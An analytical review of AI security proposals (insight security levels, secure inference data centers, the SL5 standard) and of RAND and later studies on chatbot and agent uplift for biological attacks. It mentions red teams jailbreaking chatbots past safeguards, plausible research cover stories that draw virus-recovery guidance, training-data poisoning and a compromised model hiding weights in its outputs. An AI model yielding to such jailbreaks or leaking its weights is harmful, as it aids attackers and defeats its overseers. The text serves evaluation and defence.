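The 2026 report lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as the 2024 report, which listed 38.

| Category | Weights (2024) | Insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | 3 |
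| Compromising credentials | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining access control | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mark six vectors as new:

- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
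- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside the premises
- drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation
- obtaining secrets through former employees
- poisoning training data so that a model later helps to leak insights

They describe the other 38 vectors as inherited from 2024. But the number of vectors involving access to data or networks grew from three to nine, and only two are marked as new, so the team must also have split, merged or replaced some of the old ones. The rise from 38 to 44 is therefore a poor measure of how much harder insights are to protect.

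The experts considered several attacks feasible even for amateurs, including the use of exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampered open-source software. These attacks work mainly because of the defender's mistakes. The experts worried most about human intelligence gathering and employees who accidentally reveal secrets in conversations or conference talks. A company's own AI tools can also leak secrets. For example, a coding assistant with access to all the company's code might show one team what another was supposed to keep secret.

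The evidence comes from eight interviews and from 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 while the others contributed remotely. One chapter of the report says the experts rated feasibility from 1 to 5, but another says they gave binary ratings, which the team combined and converted to a five-point scale. If the second account is right, the averages hide disagreement even more than the 2024 scores did.

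### Five insight security levels

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five kinds of attacker as the levels for weights. Each ISL includes the measures for weights at the same level and adds more. A company can still choose different targets, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

| Level | Examples of added measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
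| ISL1 | Intrusion detection, closer monitoring of key devices | Small |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal secrecy labels, no personal devices for AI research, monitoring for unusual staff behavior | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Isolated networks, soundproof and shielded rooms, required reporting of relationships, review of publications | Major |
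| ISL5 | Government-style vetting, no remote work on insights, travel restrictions, living quarters on site | Security comes before convenience, even during a breakdown |

The main principle is compartmentalization, or dividing up research so that few people know all of it. At ISL2 this is informal. ISL3 adds lists of authorized people, code words and separate nondisclosure agreements. At ISL4, encryption and the operating system block even privileged users of one compartment from accessing the others, so a spy who gets hired should learn only part of the company's research. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

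Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the same barriers stop honest researchers from combining ideas. They take no position on which insights companies should keep secret, and they call whether to share broad improvements "highly contested". But their examples show how much the field could lose through secrecy. They ask what an adversary would have gained from early access to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The inventors of this method and of the transformer published their work, and the rest of the field built on both. A company at ISL4 might have released neither. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's safety methods.

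Most experts with intelligence backgrounds considered measures such as shielded rooms essential for defending against foreign states, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Neither group disputed that the highest security levels would seriously disrupt work. RAND lists only one participant with expertise in AI research, so the participants as a whole were better qualified to judge the security benefits than the harm to research.

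### How a request would pass through RAND's data center

Model weights are easier to isolate than research insights, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a facility designed to protect them. The facility would be used only for inference, which means running a trained model to get answers, and not for training.

RAND's design has three main protections. It partitions the system, so that breaking into one part doesn't give access to the rest. It connects parts with data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction, often because one side has a light transmitter and the other has only a receiver. And it uses formally verified protocols, rules for exchanging messages that engineers have checked by mathematical proof. With these parts, a request would probably travel roughly like this:

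1. A user sends a question to an outer partition, which holds no weights.
2. The question crosses a diode into the protected partition. An attacker who hides malicious code in it cannot use the same link to get anything back.
3. A small, simple component checks that the message follows the protocol exactly and rejects it if not.
4. The model computes an answer. It runs on fixed software, so neither a user nor an intruder can install a new program in the normal course of work.
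5. The answer passes another check and leaves through a separate outgoing diode.

The outgoing link is the hardest part to secure because a compromised model could hide small pieces of its weights in its answers. A diode cannot prevent that, so the designers would also need to limit the size, format and speed of the answers.

RAND wants minimal, purpose-built components, which are easier to verify, and reserves formal methods for those that need the most assurance. But a proof that a component follows its specification doesn't help against an attack the specification doesn't cover, and it doesn't establish that the model's answers are correct or harmless.

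With limited connectivity, a model in the facility could hardly search the web or work as an agent on other people's computers. Fixed software would slow updates, and restricted physical access would make repairs harder. RAND says these constraints limit the design's general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Those users may accept a slower, less flexible service in exchange for protection from the most capable states, but a company selling a chatbot to millions of people could not.

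### From losses to a design

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) appears to describe the work behind this design. Steve Comer of RAND and William Young, a consultant, used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method associated with Nancy Leveson of MIT. STPA starts from the losses that must not happen and works back to the conditions that could cause them and the rules the system must follow to prevent them, whereas security teams often start from a list of threats and add a defense against each one.

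Suppose the loss is a foreign state obtaining the weights, which could happen if a technician carries out a storage drive. A team that starts from threats might add a search at the door, while a team using STPA would ask who or what controls the movement of drives and what conditions that control must always meet. The STPA team might then redesign the process so that technicians rarely need to enter the room.

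The RAND project began by writing down the steps in the data center's work and a generic layout. The team then removed every step and feature it could do without. For the parts that remained, it defined how each controller, whether a person or a machine, had to behave. It repeated this cycle and settled five trade-offs:

- **Availability:** the service may be slow and intermittent.
- **Software and connections:** the software is fixed and there is no networking.
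- **Design:** the system is custom-built for one purpose.
- **Materials:** few physical items may enter.
- **People:** as few as possible work on site.

These choices explain most of the constraints in the August report, though that report describes limited connectivity rather than none. They also make emergency response a surprising use to recommend, since an intermittently available service might be down when an emergency begins.

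Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose system "has limited upside". They report that the method helped executives agree on a strategy in two days instead of two months, and they quote an executive's favorable feedback. This is evidence that the method helps people make decisions, but showing that the resulting building would be more secure would require a prototype and a red team. They acknowledge that their version of the method needed subject experts and a facilitator.

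### A national sprint and an independent standard

RAND's design fits into a larger plan that Nevo proposed in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay published by the Institute for Progress in 2025. He called for a government effort of two to three years to make SL5 available if the country needed it. He argued that companies will spend too little on security on their own because they bear only part of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind rivals that don't.

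Nevo wanted the White House to coordinate the work. The National Security Agency (NSA) would help companies audit their software, and DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure code. Other agencies would work on tamper-resistant hardware and on better staff vetting, for which nuclear plant rules offer a precedent. Every three months, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems as a foreign state would, using zero-days and physical break-ins.

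For data centers, Nevo proposed a feasibility study, then small pilots that run models but don't pretrain them, and finally full-scale government-owned facilities, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The August design, from the center Nevo directs, would suit the pilot stage.

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is working on a more ambitious facility where a company could also develop models. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a preliminary version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but this doesn't imply that they endorse the text.

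The standard adds requirements to a catalog of security controls that US agencies already use. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare:

- **Network:** the company does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in "enclaves" within that network, each in a single building.
- **Software:** only tested and cryptographically signed code runs inside an enclave. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights run elsewhere on the isolated network.
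- **Outgoing data:** hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. Larger transfers go by encrypted physical media.
- **Buildings:** the rules adapt US requirements for rooms that hold classified intelligence, with shielding against stray electronic signals and no wireless devices.
- **People:** five levels of vetting apply to staff. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas unescorted, and at least two of them must be present.

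Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. Private vetting may not be enough to catch a foreign state's agents. Nobody can yet reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. Encrypted links between distant sites may not withstand a top state attacker, in which case training one model across several sites might become impractical. Some of the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks on the chip. New protections can take years because manufacturers have to build them into the chip's design.

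### The government's draft

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on such standards on 22 and 23 July 2026. According to NIST (2026), Thiergart presented the SL5 standard there and RAND's Jair Aguirre presented a "RAND SL3 Standard". SL3 may matter more in the short term, since outside experts recently judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not fully reached it.

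Days later, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) released *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft open for public comment until 25 September. It compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and identifies gaps. It divides the computing environment into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management. The draft leaves the building, staff, supply chain, and power and cooling systems to later work, although several of the most demanding SL5 measures concern these areas. NIST can publish such guidance faster than a complete standard, but following it would not make a data center safe from a determined state.

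Guo and Tomlinson also start from data centers as companies use them now. In their model, storage systems may fetch outside documents while an AI is answering, and exchange data with outside systems on behalf of AI agents. RAND and the SL5 Task Force would remove most of these connections. NIST's approach is therefore much easier for companies to adopt, while the other two offer a better chance of stopping a top state attacker.

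### What is feasible, and when

The clearest disagreement is about timing. In 2025 Nevo wrote that no existing facility or security plan could allow full use of frontier AI while defending it against the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues aim for 2028 or 2029. RAND's August report says that secure inference data centers can be built today with proven technology.

Much of this difference comes from what each facility would do. RAND's facility would run a finished model on fixed software, so it avoids some of the hardest problems in the SL5 standard, such as screening new training data and letting researchers run new code. RAND's claim is plausible for that narrow purpose. "Today" is optimistic, though, because RAND also recommends that others begin detailed design and prototyping, which would come before construction.

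A secure inference center also protects only the copy of the model inside it. If the developer trained the model in an ordinary data center, a foreign state could steal it before it reached the secure one. Protecting a new model from the start requires something closer to what Thiergart and colleagues propose, so their later date matters more to companies at the frontier.

The proposals also differ on how much government help is necessary. Nevo thought a highly secure AI data center was unlikely without federal support. The SL5 standard is meant to provide as much security as private companies can achieve on their own, but leaves open whether they will need classified contracts or new laws to vet their staff adequately. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the federal government should treat the companies' security as its own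 responsibility. An earlier RAND study outlines several ways to enforce security standards, including government rules for developers of high-risk models, a program that authorizes developers for federal use, and certification by an industry group.

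## The 2023–24 experiment on chatbots and biological attack planning

In 2023 RAND began to test whether chatbots could give users useful help in planning a biological attack, a risk that securing a model's weights does not address. It worked with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, and paid for the project from gifts and operating income. RAND published an interim report in October 2023 and the results in January 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported no statistically significant difference between plans that teams made with a chatbot and plans made without one.

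### The interim report and its reception

The October report described the method and some of the red teams' conversations with chatbots. The chatbots discussed in general terms how an attack might cause many deaths, and one suggested a cover story for acquiring a dangerous organism. Impakter reported that a chatbot at first refused to discuss such topics and that the researchers had to "jailbreak" it by wording requests to get past its safeguards.

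The report did not yet compare plans made with and without a chatbot. According to RAND's summary, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, the team found that AI can generate concerning text but left its operational impact to future research. Fast Company Middle East nevertheless suggested that the report "might be the most disturbing of all" the warnings about AI so far, and a congressional letter later cited it. It was easy to be alarmed by the published conversations because they showed what a chatbot had written but not what the same person could have found with a search engine.

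### Uplift as a measure

Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with access to an AI model than the same person could do without it. They can't test one person both ways, because the second attempt at planning the same attack would benefit from the first. They therefore randomly assign participants to groups with or without access to the model. With enough participants, the groups should differ little on average except in that access.

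The answer also depends on what the comparison group may use. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that some studies restrict this group to basic internet search, while others let it consult human experts or use other software. Mouton and his colleagues let their comparison group use the internet. They counted a model as giving a meaningful advantage only if it supplied useful information that an attacker could not readily get elsewhere.

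*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that organizations use the term "uplift" differently. Some RAND work uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute has used it for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. The word also implies an improvement, although access to a model can make people perform worse.

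### Teams, scenarios and time

The main experiment had 12 teams of three people. Each team played a malicious group and wrote an operational plan for one of four scenarios:

- a doomsday cult that wants a global catastrophe
- a domestic terrorist group that wants attention for its cause
- a terrorist faction that wants to destabilize a region for the benefit of its political allies
- a private military company that wants to prepare the ground for another state's conventional war

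Three teams worked on each of the four scenarios. One had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot labeled LLM A, and one had the internet and a second chatbot, LLM B. In total, eight of the twelve teams had a chatbot. RAND randomly assigned each team its scenario and form of access.

The teams had seven weeks, and no member could spend more than 80 hours on the task. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant experience in biology and someone who knew language models. Teams had to use English-language sources and could not use the dark web or printed material, including textbooks. A model may have learned the contents of such textbooks in training, so the ban on printed material probably favored the teams that had a model.

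RAND also ran three teams on the third scenario, all with a chatbot. Two "crimson" teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The members of a "black" team knew language models very well, including how to jailbreak them, but lacked either biological or operational experience. RAND added the black team after seeing other teams struggle to get useful answers. Including these teams, the study had 45 participants, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon.

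Mouton and his colleagues withheld the names of the two models to keep readers from drawing conclusions about particular products. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that future studies should name the models, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a result is specific to the models tested or would hold for others.

### Scoring and results

Eight judges scored the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. Half of the judges came from the organizations that had supplied the teams, two from RAND and two from Gryphon. They used a scale from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (no flaws). Scores of 1 to 3 meant that a plan was untenable, 4 to 6 problematic, and 7 to 9 satisfactory.

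The judges first scored the plans separately and then met for two days. For each plan, the judge who had given the lowest score explained it first, and then the judge who had given the highest score did the same. After the discussion, everyone scored again. This is a version of the Delphi method, which RAND developed during the Cold War to combine expert opinions.

The study's main measure, viability, is the geometric mean of the two feasibility scores, or the square root of their product. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 has an ordinary average of 3 but a geometric mean of about 2.2. Using the geometric mean penalizes lopsided plans, which makes sense because an attack needs both parts to work.

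| Access | Teams | Viability | Biological feasibility | Operational feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | 4.13 | 3.06 |
| Internet and LLM A | 4 | 3.64 | 3.63 | 3.94 |
| Internet and LLM B | 4 | 2.96 | 3.13 | 2.81 |
| Internet and either model | 8 | 3.30 | 3.38 | 3.38 |

On average, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on viability than teams without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the variation within each group, gave a p-value of 0.64. If access to a model made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 64 percent of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant only when that figure is below 5 percent.

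Neither model produced a statistically significant difference on its own. The largest apparent benefit was in operational feasibility, where teams with LLM A scored 0.88 points higher than teams with only the internet (p = 0.14). None of the 15 teams' plans reached the satisfactory range.

The extra teams' scores varied more. The crimson teams scored 2.12 and 1.25, while the black team scored 5.24, the highest in the study. But only four judges read the black team's plan, and it did not go through the joint discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put the black team below an ordinary team that used LLM A and scored 5.11. The black team's success also seems to have had little to do with its chatbot. Mouton and his colleagues attribute it mainly to careful reading of academic papers, and conclude that a team's make-up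 probably mattered more than access to a model.

### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Power falls when there are few observations or when results vary a lot for other reasons, and both were true of this experiment.

Each team wrote one plan, so the unit of observation in this experiment was the team. Later reviews make the sample look larger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) lists it as 45, which is the number of people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 teams beside the p-value of 0.64, but that p-value comes from comparing eight teams with four.

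Scores for the eight teams with a model ranged from 1.98 to 5.11. With so few teams, one unusual plan can noticeably change the result. The internet-only team on the fourth scenario, for example, spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise and scored lowest of the four internet-only teams. Without that scenario, the apparent disadvantage of teams with a model grows from 0.22 points to 0.57.

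Mouton and his colleagues acknowledge that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, but that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. That would mean 120 teams and up to 28,800 hours of work.

Both estimates look optimistic. Given how much the scores varied, the observed gap had to reach about 1.0 point to be statistically significant. If a model raised viability by 1.0 point, the observed gap would fall below that threshold by chance about half the time. Researchers usually aim for at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, which would have required a true effect of about 1.4 points. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting an effect of 0.22 points rather than 1.0 would take roughly 20 times as many teams.

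A confidence interval shows which effects are reasonably compatible with the data. The 95 percent interval for the effect of access to a model, calculated from the published scores, runs from 1.25 points worse to 0.80 points better. For LLM A alone, with four teams in each group, the interval extends to about 2 points better. The experiment therefore could not rule out a moderate benefit from the models overall or a large benefit from LLM A.

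An improvement of 0.80 points, the upper end of the combined interval, would have raised the average plan from 3.52 to about 4.3, which is still near the bottom of the problematic range. Among teams like these, it's therefore unlikely that the two chatbots together had an average benefit large enough to turn poor plans into workable ones. But an average is weak evidence about the rare team that gains far more than the rest, and that team might matter most for security.

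### No uplift, or no way to see it

One reading of the results is that the chatbots of 2023 gave attackers no measurable uplift. Mouton and his colleagues go further and conclude that those models could not usefully help plan a biological attack. They base this on the chat logs as well as the scores, having found no critical information in the logs that gave a team a meaningful benefit over the internet. Members of one team said that LLM A "just saves time", and others went back to Google because LLM A refused so many questions. LLM B was more willing to answer, but its users had to check its answers.

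This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on the number of teams in the same way, though it relies on the researchers' judgment about what counts as readily available. A model might also help by quickly gathering information that is already online but scattered. Each team had the same maximum number of hours, so saving time would affect its score only if the team used that time to improve its plan.

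The other reading is that the study could not have detected even an uplift large enough to worry a government. Walsh makes a version of this argument, noting that the same score differences might have been significant with many more participants. He also thinks RAND overstated the result when it announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a nonstate actor, because the experiment tested only planning. An attacker would still have to do the laboratory work, where a model might be more or less useful.

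The statistics better support the second reading. A p-value of 0.64 is not evidence that the true effect is zero, and Mouton and his colleagues write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They base their firmer statement about what the models could not do mostly on the chat logs. Overall, the evidence makes a large average benefit unlikely for fairly expert teams using those two chatbots with their safeguards in place.

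The experiment provides much less evidence about beginners, who might have the most to gain. The crimson teams were the closest to beginners, but RAND had no crimson team that used only the internet for comparison, so nobody knows whether the chatbots helped them. RAND also did not test models without safeguards or models retrained for planning biological attacks. Because every team had internet access, the study could not show what a model can contribute on its own.

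The plans may also have been poor for reasons that no chatbot could fix. Mouton and his colleagues suggest that the participants may have represented real attackers poorly, that the study's design may have limited them, or that such attacks are very hard to plan. To support the last explanation, they cite a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years used a biological weapon. (The report gives this share as 0.0001 percent, but it is about 0.017 percent.) Walsh suggests comparing why the plans failed as well as how they scored, since two equally bad plans can have different faults.

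Later work has tried to address the problem of statistical power. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta ran a preliminary study before its own planning exercise to check that the sample would be large enough. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, says evaluators should state what an uplift study does and does not have the power to show. The 16 studies that Paskov and her colleagues discussed with researchers had a median of 110 participants.

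RAND's experiment would be harder to repeat today because search engines now include AI, so a team with "only the internet" would also have access to a model. The 2024 result is best treated as a historical baseline for the chatbots of summer 2023, which developers have since replaced. When it came out, Mouton warned in a statement quoted by DailyAI that future models might close the knowledge gap that those models could not. In another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that the models of the day already increased the danger.

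## Later tests of AI and biological misuse

RAND's 2024 experiment found no measurable difference between attack plans that teams made with a chatbot and plans they made without one. By the end of 2025, RAND had published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a perspective rather than a research report. In it, Brent and McKelvey concluded that models released in 2024 could already guide a motivated person in developing a biological weapon. The two publications don't directly contradict each other, because the experiment scored plans written with chatbots from summer 2023, while Brent and McKelvey examined technical guidance from newer models.

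### Whether laboratory skill is still a barrier

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can't easily put into words, such as an experienced biologist's sense that a cell culture looks wrong. If making a pathogen depends on it, someone with perfect written instructions would still fail without long practice in a laboratory. Brent and McKelvey think AI companies rely too much on this barrier when they assess their models. They also think the companies' benchmarks, the standard sets of questions and tasks for measuring a model, poorly represent what an attacker would have to do. Both flaws would make a model look safer than it is.

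Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. Breivik had no real scientific training but learned to carry out difficult chemical syntheses, largely from the internet. His notes show that he had to choose between methods and solve unexpected problems as he went, the kind of skill people usually call tacit. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses, according to the blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026).

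They drew on this case, and on past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses, to list "elements of success" for a technical project. A model can explain each element in words. They argue that if tacit knowledge breaks down into such elements, much of it isn't really tacit, and a model that has learned from text can supply it.

They then discussed how to recover a live virus from synthetic DNA with three models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged the models' guidance accurate. They argue that a plausible story about legitimate research can get a model to help, and that the same kind of guidance would apply to other viruses. They recommend benchmarks built around the elements of success, and limits on who can use the most powerful models.

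The paper draws too much from the Breivik case, which shows that one determined amateur could learn difficult chemistry alone. Breivik learned it without a language model, so his case is better evidence that tacit knowledge is a weak barrier than that AI lowers that barrier. Nobody has counted the people who tried something similar and gave up. Viruses, however, grow only in living cells, which can fail for reasons a beginner can't see. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, yet its attempts at biological weapons failed.

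The conversations have a different weakness. Brent is a molecular biologist, so he would know what to ask next and would recognize a wrong answer. No beginner tried to follow the instructions, and the study didn't compare them with what the same person could have found online. Brent and McKelvey therefore measured whether the models' guidance was accurate, which is necessary for uplift but doesn't establish it. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* asks whether AI lowers the barrier or just makes the written part of the work look easier than it is.

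A randomized trial in mid-2025 tested this with novices in a real laboratory. Some had AI models and others had only the internet, and they attempted tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. About 5 percent of those with a model completed all the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the others, a difference that is not statistically significant. Active Site, the research group that ran the trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the group with AI did better at 16 of 17 individual steps. That result is weaker evidence than it looks if the same people attempted several of the steps.

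More than nine in ten novices failed with or without AI, so laboratory skill was still a serious barrier for them in 2025. But so few succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. The participants also weren't as driven as Breivik, and models have improved a great deal since.

Trained scientists are a separate concern. They already have the skills that novices lack, so a trial with novices can't show how much AI would help scientists. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

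### What models know about biology

RAND began its own benchmarking with automated grading, because human experts are slow and expensive graders and companies release new models every few months. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, asked 11 models factual questions and had them write instructions for common laboratory techniques. Another AI system graded the instructions against a checklist. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 scored highest, and models with better general reasoning also tended to do better at biology.

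Persaud and colleagues reported that the automated grader reached "parity with human experts" in early checks, meaning that it graded answers about as experts did. This does not mean that the models knew as much as experts. They called for a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy.

RAND released a broader benchmark in 2025 as a working paper. According to *BioTIER* (2026), a study of which biological questions models refuse to answer, the paper found that leading models have substantial expertise that people could use for harm as well as good.

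The clearest comparisons with human experts come from outside RAND. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models on eight sets of questions, ten times each, and found dramatic improvement between late 2022 and April 2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested an unreleased model with its biological content filters switched off. The model scored higher than every human expert on SecureBio's knowledge tests. Its results were strong but less conclusive on tests that required it to carry out biological tasks on a computer.

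A knowledge test has little left to measure once models outscore experts. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for RAND in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. A question can't separate stronger models from weaker ones if recent models all get it right or all get it wrong.

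Ellison and colleagues found that many benchmark tasks no longer give useful information, but some still distinguish between models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real risks, which is more worrying than another rise in an average score. However, the link to real risks is still a theory, and the novices' laboratory results are a reason not to assume it holds.

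Participants at a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* recommended "if-then" rules, under which a measurable sign of danger would trigger a safeguard agreed in advance. Tests that can no longer detect such a sign are therefore a problem for policy as well, because the rules depend on them.

### The Global Risk Index for biological tools

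Concern about misuse also extends to the specialist AI programs that scientists use to design proteins, develop vaccines and predict how pathogens behave, which RAND calls biological tools. In *Global Risk Index*, a RAND Europe presentation, Zakaria (2026) explains why safeguards meant for chatbots fit these tools badly. Many of the tools need only modest computing power and openly available data, so controls on advanced chips barely affect them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes little sense for a program that takes in a biological sequence and returns another. And nobody can recall a tool once its developer has released it for public download.

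In 2025 Zakaria and two RAND colleagues published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools with three researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The team defined eight categories of tools and found 890 examples in the scientific literature. Experts suggested another 196, and a targeted search added 45. The team then narrowed the list in two stages.

| Stage or rating | Tools |
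|---|---|
| Found, from 76 countries | 1,131 |
| Possibly at the frontier of capability | 367 |
| Assessed in detail, from 24 countries | 57 |
| Red: action recommended | 13 |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 |
| No immediate action required | 29 |

The rating of each of the 57 tools combines an assessment of its abilities relevant to misuse with an assessment of how well developed it is and how easily someone could get it. A capable tool that few people can obtain may therefore need less urgent attention than one that works well and is free to download.

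At least eight of the 13 red tools, or over 60 percent, are open source. Open release lets legitimate researchers check and improve a tool, but it gives an attacker the same access.

The proportion of red tools, nearly one in four, can't be generalized to all biological software, because the team picked the 57 finalists from the most capable tools and deliberately included a variety of tasks and designs. The rating also doesn't measure the probability of an attack, since a user would still need expertise and a laboratory. Zakaria recommends adding threat modeling and cost-benefit analysis to future versions, which would help assess both the risk and the drawbacks of restrictions.

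Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the public version of the index doesn't name the tools it rated. This avoids giving attackers a list of tools to seek out, but it also prevents outside scientists from disputing a rating. A university that hosts a tool rated red may not find out from the public report.

Any fixed list will soon be out of date, because most of the 57 finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore building a successor, described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. RAND plans to search for new tools automatically, have a language model do a first screening, and pass the important cases to experts. The public would see summaries, while trusted government users would get more detail. Developers would get a calculator to estimate the risk of their own tools, though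 RAND says it won't serve as a safety certificate.

### Canary and tests with AI agents

The index rates tools by what they could do for someone who knows how to use them, which normally takes deep expertise. An AI agent (a language model that can run software and use the results to choose its next step) might operate a tool for someone without that expertise.

RAND studies such questions partly through Canary, its joint project with the AI evaluator METR. According to RAND's *Canary*, the project aims to develop methods for identifying dangerous abilities before a model's release and to share them with developers and governments. RAND concentrates on misuse and METR on whether models can act autonomously, as METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) explains. By 2024, the partners had evaluated models for companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Canary* (2024),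 an account by the project's funder, The Audacious Project.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed of RAND's 2026 results with the same funding. It tested agents based on seven frontier models, first on choosing a suitable biological tool. Many scored around 80 percent when the question simply described a function, such as designing a protein. All did worse when they had to work out which tool suited a longer research scenario. Even models that answered nearly every question did worse, so refusals don't explain the drop.

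Next, the agents had to operate two tools, one that predicts how viruses evade immunity and one that designs proteins. They sometimes succeeded, but most couldn't do so every time. Many failures came from mishandling data and other problems with working unsupervised. Adding biological detail to the instructions didn't reliably help, and Lee and colleagues infer that even an expert may find it hard to predict what an agent needs to be told. Their results also suggest that agents could improve at these tasks by doing routine computer work more carefully, without learning more biology.

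Closed-weight models, which people can use only through a developer's service, often denied requests involving viral proteins or other risky subjects. Either the model refused or a separate filter blocked the exchange. These denials protect against straightforward requests, but they make it hard to measure what the model itself can do. Open-weight models offer less protection because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to comply.

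Lee and colleagues conclude that agents may make biological tools easier for nonexperts to use and that tests of the agents' design abilities are now warranted. Their evidence supports this fairly modest conclusion. They had no human participants, so they didn't measure uplift. Zakaria, one of their two peer reviewers, knew the subject well but was not fully independent, having written the Global Risk Index with Lee's coauthor Barbara Del Castello.

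### Nevo's claim about automated laboratories

Sella Nevo made a stronger claim in an interview that RAND published in July 2026. Asked what Canary had taught him, he said models can now work with cloud laboratories "end to end, with no humans involved" to design and make potentially concerning products. A cloud laboratory runs experiments on automated equipment for customers who send instructions over the internet. Nevo added that RAND's evaluations show models getting closer to making pathogens on their own, and that tests with agents had revealed many abilities that earlier tests missed.

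The point about agents is plausible, because an agent can try again after an error message and a model that answers only once can't. Nevo gave no figures for how much difference this makes. The best evidence would come from comparing the same model with and without tools on the same task.

RAND does not appear to have published a study that matches his statement about cloud laboratories. The closest is *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), by Kyle Brady and 13 co-authors. They gave agents based on eight models simulated controls for a benchtop DNA synthesizer and asked them to design DNA for it to make. All the models produced biologically coherent designs in at least some attempts.

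*Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a biologist's summary of the report, describes a clear difference between model generations. Models released before GPT-5 kept making a mistake that would have ruined their designs in the laboratory. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro avoided it and reliably met every scoring criterion. The researchers also had DNA made from a design for a harmless fluorescent protein, produced by an agent based on OpenAI's o3. Bacteria carrying the DNA glowed green, and the agent's laboratory instructions needed only minor changes.

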